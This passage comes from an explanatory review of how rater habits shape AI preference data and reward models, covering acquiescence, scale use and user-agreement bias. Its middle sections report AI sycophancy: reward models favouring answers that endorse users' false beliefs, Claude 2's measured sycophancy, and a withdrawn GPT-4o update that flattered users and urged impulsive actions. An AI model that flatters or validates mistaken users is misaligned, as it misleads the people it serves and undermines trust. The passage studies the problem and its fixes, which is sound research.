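| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% | 80.2% | 68.1% |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all for offensive language | 54.4% | 33.5% | 79.7% | 70.1% |
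| All tweets for offensive language, then all for hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% | 79.4% | 69.6% |

Raters said yes least often when both labels appeared on the same screen. Acquiescence could explain this, because the other layouts ask a separate yes-or-no question about each label. Saving effort explains it equally well, because ticking a second box takes an extra click.

The last two rows fit acquiescence less well. Raters who had already gone through their whole batch of tweets once said yes less often on the second pass (54.4% against 59.0% for offensive language, and 31.8% against 33.5% for hate speech). If tired raters acquiesced, these percentages should have risen. Kern and colleagues suggest that fatigue may have lowered the quality of the second batch, and in this task a tired rater may find "no" easier. The experiment didn't include a reversed question, such as whether a tweet was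 free of hate speech, so we can't tell from it whether tired raters acquiesce.

Training removed some of the differences between layouts. For hate speech, agreement between layouts on the majority label ranged from 0.48 to 0.60 on a scale where 1 is perfect, while agreement between the trained classifiers ranged from 0.75 to 0.84. For offensive language, the classifier trained on the single-screen labels still differed from the others. Its agreement with them ranged from 0.68 to 0.75, compared with 0.86 to 0.90 among the others. It was also the least accurate at detecting offensive language, whichever layout supplied the test labels. A classifier can average out scattered disagreement, but this one kept at least part of a consistent difference in how raters labelled.

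### Confirming a machine's suggestion

In many labelling projects, an AI system now proposes a label and the rater confirms or rejects it, a practice known as pre-labelling or pre-annotation. This turns every item into a statement that the rater agrees or disagrees with.

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *Bias in the Loop*, ran a large experiment on this set-up. They showed 2,784 raters ten tables from company reports on greenhouse gas emissions. Above each table was a sentence giving one figure "according to the AI", followed by "Is this correct?" The researchers had in fact written the suggestions themselves, which let them control the errors. They randomly varied three things:

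- whether raters who rejected a figure had to type the right one
- whether the first three suggestions were all correct or all wrong
- whether the most accurate tenth of raters would earn a bonus of £0.75

Only the last seven tables counted toward the results, and four of those had wrong figures.

Raters who had to type a correction rejected fewer of the AI's figures, both wrong and correct. These changes offset each other, so accuracy did not fall (68% with the requirement, 66% without it), and a regression that adjusted for rater characteristics found no difference. Since wrong figures outnumbered correct ones, the share of correct figures rejected must have fallen by more than the share of wrong figures accepted rose. Raters accepted more wrong figures to avoid the work of correcting them. They may have rejected fewer correct ones because having to supply the right number made them look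 for it, and they sometimes found that the AI's figure was right.

Neither the bonus nor the early errors made a meaningful difference, but raters' attitudes to AI did. About 1,200 of the raters had answered a survey on AI a week earlier, and those who viewed AI more favourably accepted more wrong figures. Sceptics were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more correct figures. Raters who had skipped the survey performed much like the enthusiasts, and a company hiring raters without screening would mostly get people like them.

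The kind of error mattered far more than any of the experimental conditions. Raters caught 82% of altered digits and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong row or column, but only 31% of errors that required applying the task's definitions. On one table, the AI's figure was right for a technical reason that few raters knew, and 79% of raters rejected it. A rater who says yes when in doubt would have accepted it. This rejection and the low catch rate for definition errors look more like people trusting what the table seemed to show than like a general habit of agreeing.

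Pooling several raters' votes doesn't reliably correct such labels. If three raters independently accept errors at the rates Beck and colleagues found, the majority accepts an altered digit 9% of the time, down from 18% for a single rater, but accepts an error of definition 77% of the time, up from 69%.

Every rater in that experiment saw a suggestion, so it can't show how the suggestions changed the labels. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) compares labelling with and without suggestions from a language model, using 350 raters on subjective tasks. The suggestions made raters more confident but no faster, and shifted the labels strongly toward the model's choices. When the researchers used the assisted labels to test language models, the models' measured performance rose. A reward model trained on labels like these would partly learn the suggesting model's choices, even though the dataset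 records the labels as human judgments.

### Telling acquiescence from trust and saved effort

A rater may accept a wrong suggestion out of a habit of saying yes, trust in the machine, or a wish to avoid the work of correcting it. Changes to the labeling screen affect these causes differently. The predictions below follow from the definitions of the causes and assume that each acts alone.

| Change to the screen | If the cause is acquiescence | If the cause is trust in the machine | If the cause is avoiding work |
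|---|---|---|---|
| Ask "Is this wrong?" instead of "Is this correct?" | Raters reject more suggestions | No change | No change |
| Present the same figure without naming the AI as its source | No change | Raters accept fewer suggestions | No change |
| Require typing after either answer | No change | No change | Raters accept fewer suggestions |

Beck and colleagues tested the effect of extra work directly by assigning it at random. Their evidence on trust is weaker because they measured attitudes instead of changing them, and people who like AI may differ from sceptics in other ways. They always asked whether the figure was correct, so acquiescence could explain some of the accepted errors in every condition.

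None of these studies isolates acquiescence in labels used to train a reward model. Hill and Roberts, and Cruz and colleagues, isolate it by reversing statements, but in political surveys. Kern and colleagues trained models on their labels without reversing the question. A study could easily combine the two designs by asking half the raters whether each answer is harmful and the other half whether it is safe, then training a reward model on each set of labels. If the two models rank answers alike, acquiescence has only changed the overall rate of yeses. If they rank long or technical answers differently, the models have learned it as part of the reward.

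## Raters who favour answers that agree with the user

User-agreement bias is raters' tendency to favour the answer that agrees with the user when the answers are equally good. Unlike acquiescence, it doesn't depend on how the rating question is worded. In the sourdough example, a biased rater prefers the answer that agrees that the dough rose for too long. When asked for the worse answer instead, the same rater picks the one that contradicts the user. Researchers can expose the bias by changing the user's opinion, for example with mirrored prompts in which two users hold opposite views.

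AI researchers call it sycophancy when a trained model tells users what they want to hear. One possible cause is that raters favour answers that agree with the user.

### Agreement in preference data

Some of the earliest evidence comes from HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic dataset in which crowdworkers chose the more helpful of two answers. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, drew 15,000 of these pairs at random. They had GPT-4 compare the answers on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more polite or closer to the user's beliefs. They coded each feature as 1 if the first answer had more of it, −1 if the second did and 0 for a tie, then fitted a logistic regression to the raters' choices:

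P(first answer preferred) = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃)

Each φ is one of these codes, and each α is that feature's weight in logits. This is the Bradley-Terry model with the gap in reward written as a weighted sum of named features. The regression correctly predicted 71.3% of held-out choices. A reward model with 52 billion parameters, trained on the same data, reached about 72%, so the 23 features seem to cover most of what a reward model could learn from these raters.

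With everything else equal, a single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by up to about 6 percentage points, which is 0.24 logits for a rise from 50% to 56%. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the features that best predicted raters' preferences, although an authoritative tone was sometimes more predictive. Raters also favoured truthful answers.

Agreeing with a user who is right is good service, but the regression didn't record whether the user was right. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, separated the two cases by using a Google language model to label whether each of the user's claims was valid and to place each answer on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. An answer counted as inappropriate agreement if it failed to challenge a claim that needed correcting. The model's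 labels matched human labels on about 92% of test items.

The team applied it to HH-RLHF, to votes from Chatbot Arena, and to Community Alignment, a dataset of choices by people in five countries. The first two columns of figures in the table show how much more often the preferred answer had the property than the other answer did. The last column is calculated from the published shares.

| Dataset | More agreeable | Inappropriate agreement | How often the inappropriate answer won when only one of the two was inappropriate |
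|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | +10.6 points | +2.3 points | 58% |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6 points | +2.0 points | 55% |
| Community Alignment | +1.5 points | +0.1 points | 50% |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that these data weaken the simple story that raters teach models to flatter. Much of the preference for agreement comes from cases where agreement was warranted. But the gaps for inappropriate agreement are small partly because, in 80% to 87% of pairs, either both answers agreed inappropriately or neither did. A reward model learns about inappropriate agreement mainly from the remaining pairs, and in HH-RLHF the inappropriately agreeing answer won 58% of those. That is a raw win rate, so those answers may also have been better in other ways.

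The averages also hide large differences between topics. When the user made an invalid claim about morality or relationships, the more agreeable answer had an advantage of 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and 3.4 in HH-RLHF, but a disadvantage of 2.3 in Community Alignment. Between low-stakes and high-stakes cases, the advantage grew from 7.8 points to 16.3 in Chatbot Arena but shrank from 12.5 to 2.9 in HH-RLHF.

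Even unbiased raters could produce a biased reward model. If most users in the data are right, raters will usually correctly prefer answers that agree with the user, and the reward model may learn to reward agreement itself. Bhattacharjee and colleagues raise this possibility but didn't train a reward model to test it.

### How training multiplies a preference

Shapira and colleagues work out what happens once a reward model has such a preference. Take one prompt in which the user states a false belief. Let A be 1 if an answer endorses the belief and 0 if it doesn't. As before, training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(βr) and rescales, with the optimization strength β in place of 1/λ. Their first theorem gives the effect on agreement:

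change in agreement rate = Cov(A, e^(βr)) / E(e^(βr))

Both the covariance and the average run over the starting model's answers. The covariance is positive when agreeing answers tend to have larger multipliers, so agreement rises in that case and falls when the covariance is negative. Since A is either 0 or 1, the formula simplifies:

change = p(1 − p)(M₁ − M₀) / (pM₁ + (1 − p)M₀)

Here p is the starting agreement rate, M₁ is the average multiplier among agreeing answers, and M₀ is the average among correcting ones.

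Suppose, for example, that the starting model endorses the mistake 30% of the time and that every agreeing answer scores 0.41 higher than every correcting one, which is the gap that a 60% win rate produces. With β at 2, M₁ is e^0.82, or 2.27, and M₀ is 1. Agreement then rises by 0.21 × 1.27 / 1.38, or 0.19, from 30% to about 49%.

Because of the factor p(1 − p), training changes the endorsement rate most when the starting rate p is near 50%. A model that initially endorsed the mistake only 2% of the time would reach about 4% with the same reward and strength.

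Developers can also use a reward model without further training, by drawing N answers and returning the one with the highest score, a method called best-of-N. In the same example, best-of-4 returns an agreeing answer unless all four candidates correct the user, so agreement reaches 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76%. A reward gap of 0.01 would have the same effect as a gap of 0.41, because best-of-N depends only on the order of the scores.

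### When the average misleads

When training is weak (small β), the covariance condition simplifies and becomes easier to measure. Because e^(βr) is then close to 1 + βr, the direction of the change depends only on whether agreeing answers have a higher average reward than correcting ones. Shapira and colleagues call this difference in average reward the mean reward gap.

They then trace the reward gap back to the raters. Their statistic is the average log-odds that raters prefer the agreeing answer, taken over pairs of one agreeing and one correcting answer drawn from the starting model. If the Bradley-Terry model fits the raters' choices exactly, the difference in reward within each pair equals its log-odds, so the statistic equals the gap, which is the mean reward of agreeing answers minus the mean reward of correcting ones.

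An average of log-odds can be negative even when the overall win rate is above 50%. This happens, for example, if agreement wins 60% of the time in nine of ten equally common types of pair and 1% of the time in the tenth, perhaps because the agreeing answer there endorses something obviously dangerous.

mean win rate = 0.9 × 60% + 0.1 × 1% = 54%

mean log-odds = 0.9 × 0.405 + 0.1 × (−4.595) = −0.095

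Raters can prefer answers that agree with the user in most comparisons while the average reward still favours answers that correct the user. Shapira and colleagues prove that this can happen at any win rate for agreement below 100%. If raters overwhelmingly reject agreement in a few comparisons, the agreeing answers in those comparisons must receive very low rewards, which can pull the average for agreement below the average for correction.

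Despite the negative average, only very light training reduces agreement in this example, and stronger training increases it. When all correcting answers have a reward of 0, nine-tenths of agreeing answers score 0.405 and the rest score −4.595. At a strength of 2, M₁ is 0.9 × 2.25 plus almost nothing, or about 2.03, and agreement rises from 30% to 46% because training almost eliminates the dangerous answers but makes the mild ones more common. The net effect changes from a fall to a rise at a strength of only about 0.1. Raters who reliably reject outrageous flattery can therefore still produce a model that agrees with more mistakes. Conversely, a few correcting answers with very high rewards can turn a rise in agreement into a fall as training gets stronger.

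Real choices don't fit the Bradley-Terry model exactly, so Shapira and colleagues also prove a version that allows for error. If all real and predicted win rates in mixed pairs lie between 10% and 90%, a mixed-pair statistic of 0.41 guarantees a positive reward gap as long as the predicted win rates are off by less than about 3.6 percentage points on average. Larger errors can make the gap negative. In one of their examples, with four answers, the raters' statistic is 0.32 in favour of agreement, but the fitted reward gap is 0.07 in favour of correction.

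### Tests on reward models

Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favour a user's mistake, using factual questions with a user's opinion attached. In some prompts, the user suggested a wrong answer but admitted to being unsure, and in others the user challenged the model's first answer. For each prompt, language models wrote 64 answers when instructed to support the user and 64 when instructed to put accuracy first. Three public reward models trained on human comparisons scored all 128 answers.

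The 30–40% figure given earlier is the share of prompts on which agreeing answers had a higher average reward than corrective ones, so the reward still favoured correction on most prompts. The share was slightly higher when the user had challenged an earlier answer, and it was similar for all three reward models, which ranged from about 0.4 to 7 billion parameters.

The researchers then split the prompts by the sign of this gap and ran best-of-N on answers from a separate model. As N grew, agreement with the mistake rose on prompts where the reward favoured agreement and fell on the others, as the theory predicts. The separate model was also more sycophantic after reinforcement learning than before it.

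This shows that a reward model's preference on one set of answers carries over to another model's answers. It doesn't link the preference to raters, because the experiment didn't measure how the reward models' raters had judged agreement. The two instructions may also have changed the style of the answers. Shapira and colleagues note that agreeing answers may sound more encouraging and that they didn't control for tone or length, so part of the 30–40% may reflect a preference for an encouraging tone.

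Better reward models also favour answers that agree with the user. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five, including the one then leading the RewardBench 2 ranking. For each model, they kept only the questions it got right when the user expressed no opinion, so a lack of knowledge couldn't explain a wrong choice. When the user suggested a wrong answer, the models chose that answer on 24% to 63% of these questions, with the ranking's leader at 31%.

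Sharma and colleagues studied the reward model behind Anthropic's commercial product Claude 2, which learned from human judgments of helpfulness and AI judgments of harmlessness. In one test, the user credited famous poems to the wrong poet. Using this reward model to pick the best of up to 32 answers made models repeat the user's error less often, but reinforcement learning made them repeat it more often. The outcome evidently depends on the training method and the prompts as well as on the reward.

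The same reward model chose less sycophantic answers when Sharma and colleagues added a request for honesty to the start of the conversation. It could apparently detect some sycophancy but didn't penalize it enough by default. Claude 2 was already sycophantic before reinforcement learning began, so the researchers conclude that earlier stages of training probably contributed too.

### A penalty for agreement

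If the reward favours agreement, a developer can subtract something from the reward of every answer that endorses a false belief. Shapira and colleagues calculate the smallest penalty that stops training from raising agreement on a given prompt:

penalty = max(0, (1/β) · log(M₁/M₀))

In the example where agreement rose from 30% to 49%, this gives half the logarithm of 2.27, or 0.41, which equals the reward gap. In the example with a dangerous tenth, it gives 0.35, even though the mean reward gap there is negative. Of all the ways to stop agreement from rising, this one changes the trained model least. But it holds agreement at the starting model's 30%, so it doesn't remove any sycophancy that model already had.

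Shapira and colleagues haven't tried the penalty themselves, but they cite Papadatos and Freedman (2024), who reduced sycophancy under best-of-N by subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward.

To apply the penalty, the developer needs a way to detect whether an answer endorses the user's belief. This is difficult when the answer only hints at support or leaves out inconvenient facts. The developer also has to know which beliefs are false, or the penalty will also apply to answers that agree with users who are right.

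Training can favour agreeing answers that a detector misses. Suppose the detector catches 80% of agreeing answers, the developer applies the 0.41 penalty, and the other numbers stay the same. The missed answers keep their full advantage and grow from 6% of all answers to 13%. Total agreement rises to 35%, and the detector misses more than a third of it.

Fein and colleagues tried to make their reward models favour agreement less by finding a direction in the models' internal activations that tracked agreement with the user and erasing it. They couldn't reduce agreement with mistaken users without also reducing agreement with correct ones or causing some other problem.

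A bias toward agreement is easier to correct if the reward scores agreement separately. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) describes a reward built from rubric scores and fitted to the choices of an AI judge, Google's Gemma, which followed Anthropic's constitution for Claude. The fitted reward gave sycophancy a positive weight even though the constitution discourages it, so human raters aren't the only source of the bias. When the researchers penalized sycophancy instead, the models became less sensitive to whether the user liked or disliked a text, although some sensitivity remained.

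### Courtesy or shared belief

Shapira and colleagues offer two explanations for why raters might favour agreement. One is courtesy, in which a rater may prefer the answer that seems kinder to the user or lets the user save face, even if the rater knows the user is wrong. The other is self-agreement, in which the rater shares the user's mistake and picks the answer that looks correct to them.

The explanations have different implications for who should rate answers. If raters pick the answer matching their own belief 80% of the time and 30% of the public shares a misconception, strangers will favour the answer that agrees with it in 0.3 × 80% + 0.7 × 20%, or 38%, of comparisons. A user who holds the misconception will favour that answer in 80%. If raters instead favour agreement purely out of courtesy, 60% of the time whatever they believe, changing raters would make no difference.

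From this, Shapira and colleagues conjecture that people who rate replies to their own prompts produce more sycophantic reward models than independent raters do. Nobody appears to have tested this directly. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites research in which participants trusted sycophantic models more and rated them as less biased, so users do seem to like agreement. Testing the conjecture would also require independent raters to rate the same answers.

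Raters may favour agreement more when they wrote the prompt themselves, but the evidence from the three preference datasets is mixed. Chatbot Arena's voters judge replies to their own prompts, while HH-RLHF instructed its crowdworkers to choose as if they had written the requests. Chatbot Arena showed a much larger preference for agreement with invalid moral claims, but its overall gap for inappropriate agreement was slightly smaller than HH-RLHF's. The datasets also differ in their topics, instructions and answers, so Bhattacharjee and colleagues can't attribute the differences to who wrote the prompt.

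Sharma and colleagues found that independent raters also sometimes favour answers that agree with the user. They collected 266 common misconceptions and showed crowdworkers two replies to a user who believed one of them. One reply agreed convincingly, and the other corrected the user and explained why. Five people judged each pair without access to the internet. The raters usually preferred the correction, but did so less often when the misconception was harder to recognize.

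The agreeing replies were unusually persuasive, because the researchers had used a reward model to pick them from 4,096 candidates. This suggests a third explanation, that a rater with no opinion of their own may believe the more convincing reply. Courtesy and prior belief don't affect the rating in that case, and independent raters would help only if they knew the subject or could look it up.

A study could separate these explanations by asking raters for their own view before they see any answers. Among raters who did not write the prompt, if those who share the user's belief favour agreement more than those who reject it, self-agreement contributes to the preference. If even those who reject it favour agreement, the likely cause is courtesy or persuasion, and checking whether they still reject it afterwards would help distinguish the two. Comparing the prompt's author with other raters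 who hold the same belief would show whether authorship has a further effect, such as the pleasure of being told one is right.

### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

The clearest case in a deployed product is an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI released it on April 25, 2025, and began withdrawing it three days later. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them toward impulsive actions.

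OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the GPT‑4o update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The company believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It adds that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses" and so probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy. Earlier that week, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company had said that it "focused too much on short-term feedback".

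A small change in how the signals are weighted can reverse the direction of training. In an invented example, the primary signal favours correction by 0.2 and the thumbs signal favours agreement by 0.6. The combined reward favours correction by 0.04 if the thumbs signal has 20% of the weight, but favours agreement by 0.04 if it has 30%.

OpenAI says that each change "may have played a part" and does not blame user ratings alone. It does not report how much weight the thumbs signal had, or any version of the update trained without it. It also does not blame paid raters or break down the primary signal that had restrained sycophancy. The case is therefore evidence about people rating replies to their own prompts, as in Shapira and colleagues' conjecture, but it includes no independent raters for comparison.

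User feedback also helped the update pass its review. Before the release, OpenAI tried it with a small number of users and got good results on their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices between answers and how much they used it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no pre-release test for sycophancy and relied on the users' feedback. If users tend to reward agreement, a more sycophantic model will look like an improvement in a trial that counts their ratings.

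## Extreme, middling and lenient use of rating scales

Unlike a thumbs-up button, scores and preference strengths record how strongly a rater approves of an answer or prefers it to another. They can therefore reintroduce the rater's habits of scale use, which cancel out when the rater only chooses between two answers.

### Counting the ends and the middle

Survey researchers measure extreme and midpoint responding as the shares of a person's answers that fall at the ends and in the middle of the scale. For example, someone who answers 20 questions on a 1-to-5 scale with six 1s, four 5s, three 3s and seven 2s or 4s has an extreme responding index of 50% and a midpoint responding index of 15%.

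A high count of extreme answers can reflect strong opinions rather than a habit of choosing the ends of the scale. A keen gardener might give 5 out of 5 to 20 statements about gardening and mean every one. Greenleaf (1992), in *Measuring Extreme Response Style*, therefore proposed using uncorrelated questions that attract equal proportions of extreme answers. He built such an index from surveys of American consumers in 1975 and 1987.

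An index of extreme responding is less noisy when its questions are unrelated. Suppose 30% of answers are at the ends of the scale. If extreme answers to different questions are independent, the standard deviation of a 20-question index due to chance is about 10 percentage points. If they correlate at 0.3 because the questions share a topic, it rises to 27 points, and the 20 questions are only about as informative as three unrelated ones.

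Equal proportions matter because a question that nearly everyone answers with a 5 reveals little about who favours the ends of the scale. A later model relaxes this requirement by estimating how well each question measures this habit (De Jong, Steenkamp and colleagues, *Using item response theory to measure extreme response style in marketing research*).

Van Vaerenbergh and Thomas, in *Response Styles in Survey Research*, recommend measuring response styles by adding unrelated questions to a survey, with five per indicator in an ordinary study and 10 to 14 in a study of response styles. Many researchers instead count extreme answers to their existing questions. In research that the review cites, the results of the two methods agreed moderately to strongly for extreme responding but hardly at all for acquiescence.

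### Why rating data needs a shared set of answers

In ordinary rating data, each rater sees different answers, so how often a rater gives extreme scores depends partly on the answers. Suppose one rater scores answers from an excellent chatbot and a broken one, while another scores answers from two mediocre chatbots. On a five-point scale, the first might give 1s and 5s 80% of the time and the second 10%, even if both would give the same answers identical scores.

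Random assignment reduces this problem, because raters who score hundreds of randomly chosen answers see nearly the same mix. It doesn't help a developer who sends medical prompts to doctors and French prompts to French speakers.

A more reliable fix is to have every rater score the same set of answers, mixed into their normal work. Differences in how many 1s and 5s they give then have to come from the raters. The answers should be to unrelated prompts, because a doctor scoring 50 medical answers may have good reason to give many 1s and 5s. Comparing raters' average scores on the shared set also gives an estimate of leniency, if each rater scores consistently from one sitting to the next.

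The set has to be fairly large. With 50 answers and 30% of scores at the ends of the scale, the index has a standard error of about 6 percentage points. That is precise enough to distinguish a rater who uses the ends 30% of the time from one who uses them 60% of the time, but not from one who uses them 35% of the time.

### Two raters, one ordering

Suppose Ana and Ben judge the same 1,000 pairs of answers. In each pair, one answer includes a worked example and the other doesn't. Both raters prefer the answer with the example in the same 800 pairs and the other answer in the remaining 200, so they agree on which answer is better in every pair.

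Ana and Ben use the scales differently. Ana gives a 5 to the answer she prefers and a 2 to the other, and always clicks "much better". Ben gives a 4 and a 3, and always clicks "slightly better".

A reward model trained with squared error learns the average score for each kind of answer. Trained on Ana's data, it predicts 4.4 for answers with a worked example and 2.6 for the rest, a gap of 1.8. Trained on Ben's data, it predicts 3.8 and 3.2, a gap of 0.6.

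Preference strength can bring the same difference into training on choices. Meta's Llama 2, a language model from 2023, used a version of the Bradley-Terry loss with a margin, m, which Wang and colleagues write as:

loss = −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected) − m)

Here m is 3 for all of Ana's judgments and 1 for all of Ben's. At a gap of 1.39, the plain loss is in balance for both raters, because σ(1.39) is 80%. Under the margin loss at the same gap, each of Ana's 800 judgments favoring the worked example pulls the gap wider with a strength of 0.83, while each of the other 200 pulls it back with a strength of 0.99. The combined pull of the 800 is much stronger, so the gap grows until it reaches 4.10.

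The table gives the gap at which each objective settles. The first row is in score points and the others are in logits, so the useful comparison is between Ana and Ben within a row.

| Objective | Ana's data | Ben's data | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error on scores | 1.8 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Plain Bradley-Terry loss | 1.39 | 1.39 | 1.39 |
| Loss with a margin | 4.10 | 2.15 | 3.36 |
| Loss multiplied by strength | 1.39 | 1.39 | 1.39 |

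If Ana rated all the cooking prompts and Ben all the tax prompts, a reward model would favour worked examples almost twice as strongly for cooking as for tax if trained with the margin loss, and three times as strongly if trained with squared error. The language model would then learn to give more worked examples about cooking than about tax because different people rated the two sets of prompts.

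Multiplying the loss by strength avoids this here because tripling the weight of all Ana's judgments leaves their balance unchanged. But Ana still outweighs Ben wherever they disagree. Also, when each pair has only one verdict, the loss keeps falling as the gap widens, so heavier weights can widen it further before training stops.

The strength of a verdict is useful when it varies with the answers. If Ana clicked "much better" for her 800 choices of the worked example and "slightly better" for the other 200, the multiplied loss would settle at a gap of 2.48. That gap would be reasonable if the worked examples helped a lot whenever they helped at all. But the reward model is trained on the same label whether a strong verdict reflects a large difference or an emphatic rater.

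### Scores against choices at NVIDIA

NVIDIA's HelpSteer2-Preference dataset is useful for comparing these objectives because it has both scores and preferences for the same prompts and answers. Its guidelines also leave raters less freedom than Ana and Ben had. "Slightly better" is for minor differences or matters of taste, when the answers are equally correct and follow the instructions equally well. If one answer is correct and the other isn't, the rater should choose "much better". Every option has a label in words, and Van Vaerenbergh and Thomas cite one survey experiment in which this format reduced extreme responding.

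The filtering described earlier removes every pair whose three retained judgments don't all favour the same answer. Wang and colleagues discarded the 10% of pairs whose retained judgments spanned more than two points. Because the scale has no zero, judgments on opposite sides can pass that test only if they are −1 and 1. Three such judgments average a third of a point in one direction, which rounds to zero, so the team discarded those pairs as well.

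This left 7,118 pairs, in which the retained judgments can differ only in strength. Raters' use of the scale can still affect how much a pair counts. If two raters click "slightly better" (1) and a third clicks "much better" (3), the average is 1.67, which rounds to 2, so one emphatic rater doubles the pair's weight in the multiplied loss.

The next table shows accuracy on RewardBench for the three losses that use preferences. In the last column, training started from a reward model trained on helpfulness scores. That model reached 93.0% before this further training.

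| Loss | Started from a language model | Started from the score-trained reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Plain Bradley-Terry | 91.5% | 92.7% |
| With a margin | 91.5% | 93.0% |
| Multiplied by strength | 92.7% | 93.7% |

Only the multiplied loss improved on the score-trained model. Wang and colleagues conclude that the choice between scores and preferences matters little as long as the loss makes good use of preference strength. They note that the multiplied loss, unlike the margin loss, doesn't assume a minimum gap between the two rewards. This fits the example of Ana and Ben, in which the margin widened the gap because of a habit of speech.

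RewardBench can't show how much scale use matters, because it tests only the order of the scores. A reward model whose gaps between scores are far too wide could do as well on it as one with accurate gaps.

Tests of the resulting language models would be more informative, but the published ones show little difference. The NVIDIA team adapted the three losses to direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on preferences without a separate reward model. On Arena Hard, a benchmark of difficult prompts, the plain, margin and multiplied versions scored 52.8, 52.6 and 52.9, with confidence intervals of about ±3 points. The multiplied version had a small lead on another benchmark, which the team took as support for using preference strength, but differences this small could easily be noise.

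Leniency can also affect development through score-trained models. Their outputs usually stay within the raters' 0-to-4 range, so a developer can use a fixed cutoff to select training examples. By contrast, the team's best preference-trained model gave rewards from −33.5 to 2.65, which are meaningful only relative to the rewards for other answers to the same prompt. Suppose a score-trained model's scores average 2.8 with a standard deviation of 1, and the cutoff is 3.5. About 24% of answers pass. If the raters were all half a point more lenient, 42% would pass, although the answers would be ranked the same.

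Developers can also estimate the strength of a preference without asking raters for it. Lin and colleagues trained a reward model on choices without strength ratings, used it to calculate the reward gap between the two responses in each pair, and kept the pairs with large gaps for further training. When GPT-4 judged 512 of the pairs 12 times each, its verdicts were more consistent on pairs with large gaps. Models trained on the selected pairs performed better, despite having less data. This method keeps raters' use of strength labels out of the data, but it can't remove a preference raters share for some kind of answer, because the first reward model has already learned it.

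### When the same people score and choose

If scores and choices differed only because of how raters use the scale, a rater would prefer the same answer in both formats. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, tested this with 33 people on a graduate computer science course. They took 720 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, half from its helpfulness data and half from its harmlessness data. Each participant scored 80 answers one at a time from 1 to 5 and, at a different time, compared the same answers in 40 pairs. For each pair, they chose the better answer or neither, and if they chose one, they said whether it was a little or much better. Two people judged each pair.

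The researchers subtracted one score from the other, limited the difference to between −2 and 2, and compared it with the stated preference. The correlation was 0.55, so each measure accounts for about 30% of the variation in the other. Participants gave the same verdict in both formats 60% of the time, counting "neither" as a verdict. They reversed their preference in 12% of cases.

For comparison, two different people judging the same pair agreed 54% of the time when the researchers derived verdicts from scores and 59% of the time when people chose directly. Changing the format therefore altered verdicts almost as often as changing the person did. The difference was larger on a measure that corrects for chance agreement, which was 0.50 for the same person across formats, compared with 0.38 and 0.40 for different people.

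Scale use alone can't explain the reversals. Dsouza and Kovatchev suggest that the formats may measure different things, or different aspects of the same thing. This is plausible, because raters tend to compare a single answer with an imagined ideal but focus on the differences when they see two answers together. But people may also change their minds between sittings. Without a group that did the same task twice, we can't tell from the 0.55 how much of the difference comes from the format.

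In NVIDIA's data, the correlation between preferences and differences in helpfulness scores was 0.90. Raters made both judgments together, so they could keep them consistent, and averaging across raters removed noise. This correlation is therefore weak evidence that scores and choices would match if raters made them separately.

The choice of format also affects which pairs look contested. Dsouza and Kovatchev found that the size of the disagreement on a pair in one format correlated at only 0.2 with its size in the other. A developer who discards contested pairs would therefore keep different data depending on the format. The pooled scores showed no visible pile-up of 3s, but this doesn't rule out midpoint responding by individuals, because one person's 3s can offset another's 1s and 5s.

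### The dispute over how much styles matter

Survey researchers disagree about how much harm response styles do. In *Response styles in marketing research*, Baumgartner and Steenkamp (2001) used large samples of consumers from 11 European Union countries and found that response styles can raise or lower correlations between scales. Correcting for these styles reduced the correlation between health consciousness and ethnocentrism, which has no obvious theoretical basis, from 0.28 to 0.02. The correlation between health consciousness and quality consciousness, which is easier to explain, fell from 0.40 to 0.20. Van Vaerenbergh and Thomas cite these figures to argue that response styles are often a serious threat to research.

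Simulations suggest that the threat is usually smaller. Plieninger (2018), in *Towards a deeper understanding of response styles through psychometrics*, generated answers affected by extreme responding and acquiescence, then analysed them without correcting for either style. The bias was small to negligible in many situations but grew as the styles became more strongly correlated with the trait being measured. Pargent's (2017) results in *Detection, avoidance, and compensation* were also consistent with a small effect of extreme responding.

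The two positions are compatible. Extreme responding can be very common, as it seems to be in the questionnaires that accompany the PISA school tests, and still distort the results very little if it is unrelated to the trait the researcher wants to measure. The dispute is about how often the style and the trait are related. A survey researcher can't prevent them from being related, because both belong to the same person.

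A developer has more control and can assign answers to raters at random, which makes raters' styles unrelated to answer quality on average. Plieninger's favourable case should therefore apply to much rating data, with scale use mostly adding noise or stretching all the gaps by a similar amount. This expectation fails in at least three situations.

Emphatic raters can skew the reward model when they share a preference that other raters lack. Suppose 30% of raters always click "much better" and the rest always click "slightly better". If everyone prefers confident answers 53% of the time, the multiplied loss, which gives "much better" votes more weight, gives confident answers a bonus of 0.12, the same as the plain loss. If the emphatic raters prefer confident answers 60% of the time and the others 50%, the overall vote is still 53%, but the bonus under the multiplied loss rises to 0.23.

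Response styles can also affect a reward model when different groups of raters handle different work. Van Vaerenbergh and Thomas cite studies in which people answering in a second language used the midpoint of the scale more and the ends less. They also cite a finding that national characteristics explain about 75% of the differences between countries in extreme responding. If a company sends coding prompts to one country and creative writing to another, the sizes of the gaps between its model's reward scores may partly reflect how raters in each country use the scale.

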